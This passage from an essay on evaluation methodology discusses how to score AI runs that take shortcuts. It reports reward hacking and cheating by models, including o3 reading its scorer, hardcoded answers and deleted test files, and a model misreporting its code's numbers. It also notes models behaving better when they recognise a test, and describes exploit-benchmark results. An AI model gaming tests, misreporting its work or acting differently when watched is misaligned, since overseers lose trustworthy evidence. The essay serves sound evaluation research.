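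Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The longer tasks should make the curve less dependent on a few runs, but evaluators will still need a rule for scoring runs that took shortcuts.

### What each rule assumes

To see what the three rules assume, suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It passes without a shortcut in four runs, takes a shortcut in three and fails in three. The evaluator wants to know how often the model would have passed if no shortcut had been available.

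The answer depends on the three shortcut runs. Let q be the share of them in which the model would otherwise have passed honestly. Its true success rate is then:

(4 + 3q) / 10

| Rule | Reported score | Value of q that makes it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as failed | 4/10 = 40% | 0 |
| Discard | 4/7 = 57% | 4/7 |
| Mark as passed | 7/10 = 70% | 1 |

Marking the shortcut runs as failed is right only if the model could not have passed any of them honestly. Discarding them assumes that it would have passed them at the same rate as the other seven. If q is above zero, METR's standard rule underestimates even the intended capability, apart from any harm the shortcut itself could do.

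A model that takes shortcuts only when it is stuck has a q near zero. On an impossible task, q is exactly zero because there is no honest solution. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

But a model may also take a shortcut just because one is visible. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on one set of tasks as on another (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*). On the set with more hacking, o3 could read the entire scoring program, which METR thinks may have prompted the hacking. Those tasks may also have been harder. If the visible scorer was the main cause, the hacking is weak evidence of whether o3 could have solved the tasks legitimately.

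On one of these tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run. Discarding those runs would leave none to score, and marking them as failed would give a score of 0% whether or not the model could do the task.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, suggests another way q could be above zero. Models had ten minutes per problem, and with more time, a model that started by hardcoding the expected answers might have gone on to find a real solution.

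### Closing the loophole and running the task again

Evaluators can estimate q by removing the shortcut and repeating the task. If the model in the example passes half of its new runs, (4 + 3q)/10 = 0.5, so q is 1/3. The rerun gives the success rate directly, but q is useful for judging similar tasks that still have a shortcut.

Ten new runs would be too few to estimate q precisely. A 50% success rate over ten runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so q could easily be anything from 0 to almost 0.9. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to 5 points, or about 0.17 in q. But repeating 30-hour tasks a hundred times would add a lot of work, and METR says a full evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks.

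The repair may also block a legitimate solution, or the model may find another loophole. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports on reward hacking state the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

Telling the model not to cheat is easier but less reliable. METR added such instructions to one of o3's tasks and ran each wording 20 times. The model still planned to hack in most runs.

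Some newer models do respond to wording. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the added line reduced the share only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative.

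A lower shortcut rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining passes are genuine. On another benchmark, peralice at first thought the few runs marked as cheating were grading errors, because Fable 5.2's account of them seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used. An evaluator who relied on the model's description would have counted those runs as genuine.

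### How often models attempt shortcuts

In its July 2026 study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, AISI defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. CAISI's definition is broader because it also counts unintended solutions that break no rule.

GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates for the other models were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat.

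These figures are lower bounds, because AISI used a language model to search the logs, which may have missed some attempts. They count attempts whether or not they succeeded. AISI manually reviews the logs behind its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has gone undetected in them.

Whether a shortcut succeeded matters for scoring. A model might look for a leaked answer, find nothing and then solve the task properly. An evaluator who failed every run with an attempted shortcut would wrongly fail this one. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run scores about 0.3 for a first suspicious action, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more if the submitted work contains a deliberate way round the checker. An evaluator could fail only the runs that score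 0.85 or more.

Other cases are harder to classify. *EvilGenie* describes models that deleted the test files after passing the tests, which is undesirable but does not affect the result. In METR's tests, o3 often tried to read answers that were not available. METR counted this as reward hacking but was not sure it was really cheating.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. NIST, however, reports that more capable models generally cheated more in the experiment with impossible benchmarks. The two results may be compatible, because tasks with no honest solution give models more incentive to look for shortcuts, and five models are too few to rule out a weak trend.

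Later results also vary widely between developers. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios designed to reveal reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a model's score is the share of runs it passes, counting successful shortcuts as passes rather than failures raises the score by the share of runs that contain one. The choice of rule would therefore hardly change the score of a model that cheats in 1% of runs, but could determine the result for one that cheats in most of them.

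Evaluators can apply a rule only to the shortcuts they find, and any they miss will count as passes. Asking the model does not reliably reveal them. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often no help either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases.

### When each rule works best

Marking shortcut runs as failed works best for comparing models on the intended capability, because it avoids the unfairness that NIST warns about. If two models can each solve four of ten tasks as intended, but only one exploits a loophole in three others, counting shortcuts as successes would give that model 70% and the other 40%. Failing those runs also keeps a worthless trick, such as switching off a check, from looking like skill.

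Marking shortcut runs as passed gives an upper limit on the model's score. If that limit is below a danger threshold, a developer can show that the model is below the threshold without finding the shortcuts or estimating q. This did not help with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model's upper estimate was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Marking a run as passed is also right when the shortcut transfers and the score is meant to support a harm claim.

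Discarding a run is most justified when the shortcut arose by chance, such as when a faulty setup leaves an answer file in some runs but not others. The remaining runs are then a fair sample of what the model can do. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a method for measuring reward hacking in text-based games, excludes runs with hacks from its "hack-free win rate", which is the chance of winning given that the model did not hack.

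Discarding shortcut runs is misleading when a model takes shortcuts mainly on tasks it cannot otherwise solve. Suppose it solves ten easy tasks without a shortcut, takes a shortcut on nine hard tasks and fails one other hard task. Discarding the nine shortcut runs gives it a score of 10 out of 11, or 91%, although it can solve only half of the 20 tasks without a shortcut. METR's curve reduces this problem by accounting for the length of each task, but its estimates for long tasks are then based on little or no data from such tasks.

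### Two scores

Evaluators could report one score for how well a model does the intended task and another for the harm it could do by any means, because no single score can show both.

Some evaluators already record part of what this would require. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separately records whether each result is correct and whether the model exploited the test to get it. The reviewing system in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* can flag a run as an "unintended solution". Neither label shows whether the exploit would cause harm outside the test, so a hazard evaluator would have to add that judgement.

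Suppose the ten runs in the earlier example were attempts to break into a practice server. In one of the shortcut runs, the model got in through an unplanned weakness that real servers also have. In the other two, it copied the flag from an answer file.

- **Intended capability:** between 40% and 70%, depending on q. A rerun without the shortcuts would narrow the range.
- **Harmful effect by any route:** between 50% and 70%. The model broke in during five runs, and nobody knows whether it would have done so in the two runs with the answer file.

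The harm score should also include the effects of runs that failed the task. A model that deletes a stranger's data while looking for the flag has caused harm, even if it never finds the flag and its ordinary score is zero.

NIST's concern about fairness applies differently to harm scores. A model that obeys a rule against attacking neighbouring systems would get a lower harm score than one that breaks it, even if both are equally able to attack them. Someone misusing the model would not give it that rule. Evaluators could therefore do separate runs in a sealed environment where the model is allowed to use any route. The model may still hold back if it recognises that it is being tested, so this score could also be too low.

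Two scores are less useful when a test has no harmful effect to observe. Most of METR's tasks are ordinary software and research work, and a model that copies the expected answer has not hurt anyone. METR treated GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as evidence about how the model tends to behave, separately from what it can do. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models showed much less cheating, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

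The harm score also requires more judgement than a single pass mark, because evaluators have to decide which routes would work outside the test. They may disagree, so they would need to publish how they classified each run. A developer whose safety framework has a single threshold would still have to decide in advance which score to compare with it.

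## Which artifact-removal practices still apply when underestimation is the main worry

Which score a developer should act on depends partly on which mistake would do more harm. Language researchers mostly worried about crediting a model with an ability it lacked. In a hazard evaluation, that mistake may keep a harmless model from being released, but overlooking a real ability may lead to the release of a dangerous one. Some methods for removing artifacts prevent undeserved credit but also hide real abilities.

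### What unequal costs change

Suppose that missing a hazard costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. (This figure and the others in the example are illustrative.) Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, and let a false alarm cost 1 unit. Holding the model back then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and releasing it has an expected cost of 20p. Holding it back is cheaper when:

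20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 50%.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has the ability, and the model then passes a test. The likelihood ratio is the chance of such a pass if the model has the ability, divided by the chance if it doesn't. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

| How the model passed | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
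|---|---|---|---|
| It picked the longest answer, which it would do with or without the ability | 1 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| It produced a working exploit, which is ten times likelier with the ability | 10 | 10 to 49 | 17% |

The exploit raises the probability well above the 4.8% threshold, so the developer should hold the model back. Starting from 2%, any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.45 would be enough. If missing a dangerous ability were only as bad as holding back a safe model, the ratio would have to exceed 49. Fairly weak evidence is therefore worth acting on when missing a dangerous ability is much worse. The longest-answer pass still isn't evidence, because its ratio is 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. If the evaluator had started at 6%, the developer should have held the model back before the test, regardless of the pass.

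A failed test can also be uninformative. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would fail the test one time in five, while a model without it would always fail. If the test works properly, a failure lowers the probability to 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%, and the developer can release the model. But if a broken tool made every model fail, the probability should stay at 10%. An evaluator who overlooked the broken tool would clear a model that the developer ought to hold back.

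### Underclaiming and false alarms

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned language researchers that many papers in their field now implied that the best models were much weaker than they really were. He still accepted the surprising failures that McCoy, Niven and others had found, and he thought hype was a real problem.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study that fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding distracting text. The best system scored 39 on one set of altered items. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference, and found that the median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years.

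He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He did not ask the same for successes, because developers try to preserve successes in the next generation of models and fix failures. For the same reason, a model's failure on a hazard test goes out of date sooner than a success.

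Bowman's concern included catastrophic risks. He argued that people cannot prepare for dangerous systems without a clear picture of what current ones can do. He also thought that if fears about AI were unfounded, showing this would be valuable because it would free money for other uses and make regulators less likely to block useful technology.

False alarms in hazard evaluations do similar harm. Defenders may lose a tool they need, since writing an exploit is also a way to find out how severe a flaw is. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face. Developers may also start to ignore alarms if most turn out to be false. If a missed hazard were only five times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1/6, or 16.7%, and the working exploit in the example would barely reach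 it.

The table applies this to the main practices for dealing with shortcuts.

| Practice | Error it removes | Error it can add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baselines | Mistaking cue-following for knowledge | Mistaking knowledge for cue-following | Keep as a diagnosis |
| Deleting items that strong models solve without the question | Scores inflated by cues | Losing items that also measure knowledge | Report both scores |
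| Adversarial filtering | Scores inflated by easy items | Low scores for capable models | Risky; never use it to clear a model |
| Contrast sets, and reruns with the loophole closed | Credit for a cue or loophole | Failures caused by a bad edit or repair | Keep |
| Fresh private items and sealed answer files | Credit for copied or memorised answers | Withholding what a real attacker would know | Keep |
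| Failing every unintended route | Credit for useless tricks | Ignoring attacks that work elsewhere | Replace with a check for transfer |
| Transcript review | False passes and false failures | Mistakes by the reviewer | Keep, and read failures too |
| Grading by method | Credit for lucky answers | Discounting answers that an attacker could check | Report both scores |
| Credit for separate stages | Zeros for models that get most of the way | Mistaking progress for a usable attack | Add |

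### Removing or rewriting test items

Partial-input baselines are easy to run, but a high baseline score is only a warning sign. A hazard evaluator who finds one should investigate further, for instance by asking the questions without answer options, before lowering any model's score.

Deleting the items that strong models solve without seeing the question can throw away real evidence of knowledge, as it did with the WMDP biology questions. Evaluators can report the score both with and without these items without further testing. The deletion affects the decision only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of a danger threshold, and in that case the evaluator can examine the deleted items one by one.

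Adversarial filtering is riskier because it selects items that models get wrong. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite, which repeatedly deletes predictable items, to filter only test data. They applied it to four language tests, using each of 18 models in turn to identify items that were too easy. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI test. When the researchers filtered it using the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

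The models had not changed, so the fall in their scores is not new evidence about their abilities. Their ranking also became unstable, and a model did especially badly when the filtering model shared its base. The filter kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been defensible. Bowman calls absolute scores on tests that people wrote to defeat a particular model "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Even a careful person could score 0% on a test made up of items on which they had disagreed with the majority. AFLite avoids the most direct form of this problem because it relies on weak classifiers, but he warns that it can still distort scores by any amount.

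A high score on a filtered test would still be good evidence of ability, because the model would have solved items that other models failed. A low score gives almost no assurance that the model lacks the ability. An evaluator could therefore use a filtered test to flag a dangerous ability, but should never use one to rule it out.

Contrast sets and reruns do not have this bias, as long as the editors don't select edits because a model fails them. They also test the whole model, so they can reveal an ability as well as its absence. For example, a model that picked the longest answer may still pick the right one when it is the shortest. The main risk is that the edit or repair makes an item impossible, in which case failing it would not show that the model lacks the ability. People can check for this by attempting the edited questions themselves or by running a known solution on the repaired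 task.

### Private items and sealed answers

Copying an answer key is useless outside the test, so evaluators lose little by preventing it. CAISI recommends deleting files and version histories that reveal solutions, and scoring code with extra tests the agent cannot see.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that needed such a repair in CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research. In one task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 ran none of the scripts and instead read the labels in the plotting script.

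Evaluators can also restrict internet access too much. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but in its cyber tests it lets agents install software and visit approved websites. It had seen agents use the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading a programming language's documentation. For the attack on the hospital, where agents may legitimately use published attack code, evaluators should hide only the test's own answers and leave the rest of the internet open.

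Fresh test items stop a model from passing with memorised answers, but a model can also memorise information that works outside the test. In a CVE-Bench run that Mohl and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 got into a data-viewing program using a secret key written into the program's code. The model did not try to find the key and apparently recalled it from its training data. The human grader was unsure whether this was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge. The run does not show that the model can discover such keys, but the same attack could work on anyone still running the flawed version, because the key is part of the real program. A hazard evaluator should therefore count the attack when assessing the threat to those users.

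### Checking unintended routes for transfer

In its revised CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI tells agents that an attempt will fail if it causes the required effect without exploiting the assigned flaw. This rule suits CAISI's question, which is whether agents can exploit published flaws, but *ExploitGym* shows how much capability a hazard evaluator would miss by applying it to every test.

Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent an input that triggers a known flaw in real software, such as a browser component or the Linux kernel. The agent has to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a secret string. Wang and colleagues record whether the agent got the string by any means, and separately whether it used the assigned flaw.

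| Model | Got the string by any route | Used the assigned flaw | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |

GPT-5.5 has about three quarters as many successes as Mythos Preview under the stricter count, but the two models are nearly equal under the looser one.

Agents that took another route had usually come across a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. Less often, they decided they could not exploit the assigned flaw and searched the software for others. Wang and colleagues call these results an important sign of capability, but they still use the stricter count as their main measure because it allows fairer comparisons and helps defenders judge how severe a given flaw is. They note that agents may already know about flaws in old software versions, so an alternative route was not necessarily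 a discovery.

A hazard evaluator could check whether a shortcut would transfer to real targets instead of automatically failing the run. The check would establish whether the harmful effect occurred, whether targets in the threat model have the same weakness, and whether the attack still works on a fresh copy of such a target with its usual defences. AI judges can help identify which runs used a shortcut. On 58 *ExploitGym* runs labelled by human experts, one judge agreed with the experts every time about whether the agent had used the assigned flaw, and another agreed 56 times. Deciding whether a shortcut would work elsewhere requires more knowledge of real targets.

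Wang and colleagues tested part of this. They ran the main experiment with common security defences off, then turned the defences on and repeated the tasks where the agent had succeeded using the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The exploits that still worked are much better evidence of a threat to a well-defended bank, though the others could still matter for a target without those defences. The rerun excluded the 159 successes by other routes in the top two rows, so nobody knows how many of those would have survived.

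When an evaluator cannot tell whether a shortcut would also work outside the test, it is safer to treat it as a possible hazard and investigate further than to mark it as a failure, because underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it.

### What transcript review finds

Checking for transfer and searching for copied answers both require reading the model's transcripts. Evaluators usually do this to catch false passes, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that it is just as necessary for finding false failures.

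Their main example is the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and those where stronger agents did relatively worse, then used AI judges and manual checks to look for mistakes. They found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. For example, one tool was supposed to upgrade a passenger's cabin but changed only the price.

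Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% without the flawed tasks. These figures imply that the flawed tasks averaged only 1.6%. Dropping any 25 tasks that models almost always fail would have raised the score about as much, so the increase does not by itself prove that the tasks were faulty. The specific errors and an earlier review by a team at Amazon, which flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks, are better evidence. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that review only after finishing their own.

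Hazard evaluations have similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which installing some missing software packages raised performance by 10%. Mohl and colleagues mention a UK AI Security Institute review of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had used the answer-submission tool to decline about 30% of its tasks. A scorer given only the submissions would record those refusals as inability.

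Some *ExploitGym* failures also had little to do with skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after deciding the flaw could not be exploited. Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks under the two-hour limit, and in a separate six-hour trial it was still finding new exploits well after the second hour. Evaluators should treat such runs as missing evidence and repeat them with a longer limit, a different prompt or a version of the model that refuses less. Refusals still matter to the separate question of what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

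Reading every transcript by hand is impractical, so Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners for four kinds of flaw and compared them with human graders on benchmarks including CORE-Bench and CVE-Bench. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a scanner finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The best F1 was 0.74 for guessable tasks but only 0.27 for broken tools.

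But F1 gives no extra weight to missed cases, and a hazard evaluator should. GPT-5.4's broken-tool scanner found 74% of the real cases, although the estimate is very uncertain (42% to 100%). Its F1 was low mainly because of false flags. Together, the F1 and the 74% imply that only about one flag in six was right. If people can check the flags, such a scanner is quite useful for finding false failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scanner found only 17% of the real cases, which is too few to be useful for this.

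The scanners often flagged runs wrongly because they lacked context. Failed commands are common in agents' work, and in CORE-Bench getting the software to run is part of the task. The scanners also flagged nearly every CVE-Bench run for access to hidden information, because looking for such information is much of what an attacker does. CAISI found that its reviewing system made fewer mistakes when given the intended solution. CAISI started with "overzealous" reviewers, had people check the results, and then tightened the criteria. Hazard evaluators can use the same method, but they should classify each flagged solution rather than automatically count it as a failure.

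Reviewers also need many transcripts to rule out a rare flaw. If 5% of transcripts contain the flaw and a scanner detects half of those cases, the probability that it finds none in 120 independent transcripts is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. Mohl and colleagues therefore recommend scanning at least 120 transcripts to rule out a rate of 5% or more. For a rate of 0.3%, which CAISI found for successful cheating on Cybench, the same calculation gives about 2,000 transcripts.

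*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that AI judges could still find signs of capability in transcripts from tests that had become too easy to separate models by score. These signs were spread throughout the transcripts, so removing the first, middle or last third of each one made the judges' predictions only slightly worse. Reading only part of a transcript is much riskier when looking for shortcuts, because a single command may be the only trace of a copied answer.

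Kirgis and colleagues also answer the objection that "a win is a win", however the agent achieved it. They reply that a test should predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and an approach that worked once may fail if the setting changes slightly. This is a good reason to read the transcript of an unplanned success, but it does not justify failing the run, because the reviewer may find that the approach would still work.

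### Grading by method

A reviewer may object to how a model found an answer even when it copied nothing. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) discount correct answers to science problems when the model replaced an essential step with guessing, enumeration or numerical search. They accept methods that differ from the reference solution and allow enumeration where it is a legitimate way to solve the problem.

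Researchers gave 11 models hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. A panel of AI judges, tuned against experts' labels, then decided which solutions relied on shortcuts. The share of correct answers discounted for this reason ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers without a shortcut | Share of right answers discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
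| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found a sequence of primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues discount this solution because the problem called for an argument from number theory. But someone who needed the factors would have them and could confirm them by multiplying. Some encryption depends on factoring being hard, and keys whose prime factors lie close together are weak because a similar search can find those factors.

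An attacker can use a guess if it is easy to check. Trying a password or running an exploit against a practice server takes moments, so a list of 20 candidates that includes the right one may be almost as good as the answer. In a laboratory, each check may take weeks and use up scarce materials, so the same list is much less valuable. Someone who cannot check the candidates may be worse off for having the list. Only 7% of GPT-4.1's shortcut solutions reached the right answer, so a person who trusted them would usually be misled.

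Recalled answers are harder to classify. In chemistry, 60% of the shortcuts were answer guesses, in which a model typically recalled a compound and checked that it fitted the clues. Such a guess does not show that the model can identify an unfamiliar compound. But an attacker who needs a known fact does not need its derivation, so a model that reliably recalls such facts could provide real help.

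Compared with the experts, the judges missed 39% of the shortcut solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. Ren and colleagues infer that their figures understate how common shortcuts are. The wrong flags are more worrying for a hazard evaluator, because failing every flagged solution would reject about one in six sound solutions.

Ren and colleagues also told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of right answers reached without a shortcut fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. We would expect this share to rise if the models could properly derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts, so the result suggests that they mostly could not. On contest-level mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share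 from 51.9% to 56.2%. In physics, the strictest version lowered it from 26.7% to 20.9%, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions can suppress honest solutions.

Hazard evaluators should therefore leave these instructions out of the main run and use them only in a separate one. They can report both of Ren and colleagues' scores and say whether they think the attacker in the threat model could check the discounted answers.

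### Credit for stages of an exploit

Pass-or-fail scoring can also underestimate a model, because a model that almost completes an attack gets the same zero as one that makes no progress. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack into 16 stages and verifies each one separately. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, with its normal defences switched on.

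The stages form five levels: reaching the faulty code, making the program misbehave, gaining limited control inside V8, extending that control past V8's protective boundary, and redirecting the program to run code of the agent's choosing. In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control on 16 of the 41 flaws and Claude Haiku 4.5 on none, but neither ran its own code on any, so scoring only the final stage would have given both models the same score. Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 18.

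To verify control inside the program, the grader hides a new random value each time and checks whether the agent's code can, for example, read or change it. Agents submitted 429 attempts that hard-coded a memory address, which would have worked only if the layout had stayed the same, and none earned credit. This rules out a shortcut that would be useless elsewhere, but doesn't dictate how the agent must gain control.

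Lee and Brumley credit a stage only if the submission works in all three rounds of a check, which they say deliberately undercredits unreliable exploits. If the rounds are independent, an exploit that works half the time has a 1/8 chance of passing all three, while an attacker who could try it three times would have a 7/8 chance of succeeding at least once. Agents may submit as often as they like, which reduces the undercrediting, and a hazard evaluator could remove it by also recording how many rounds each submission passed.

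The test's setup can also hide ability. In a second experiment, Lee and Brumley added reminders during the run, such as a prompt to submit partial work. The number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained at least limited control rose from 13 to 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8. An evaluator mainly worried about underestimation should try both setups and use each model's better result.

Credit for completing a stage has to follow the same rule about evidence as credit for any other pass. All nine models reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, largely because the instructions included the patch for each flaw. A result this common has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. The later stages separate models much better, and they matter most if the threat model includes a skilled attacker who could finish a partial exploit by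 hand.

Lee and Brumley also list what even the final stage doesn't test. An attacker would still have to turn the exploit into something that does useful work, keep security software from detecting it, and make it succeed on a browser whose exact version is unknown.
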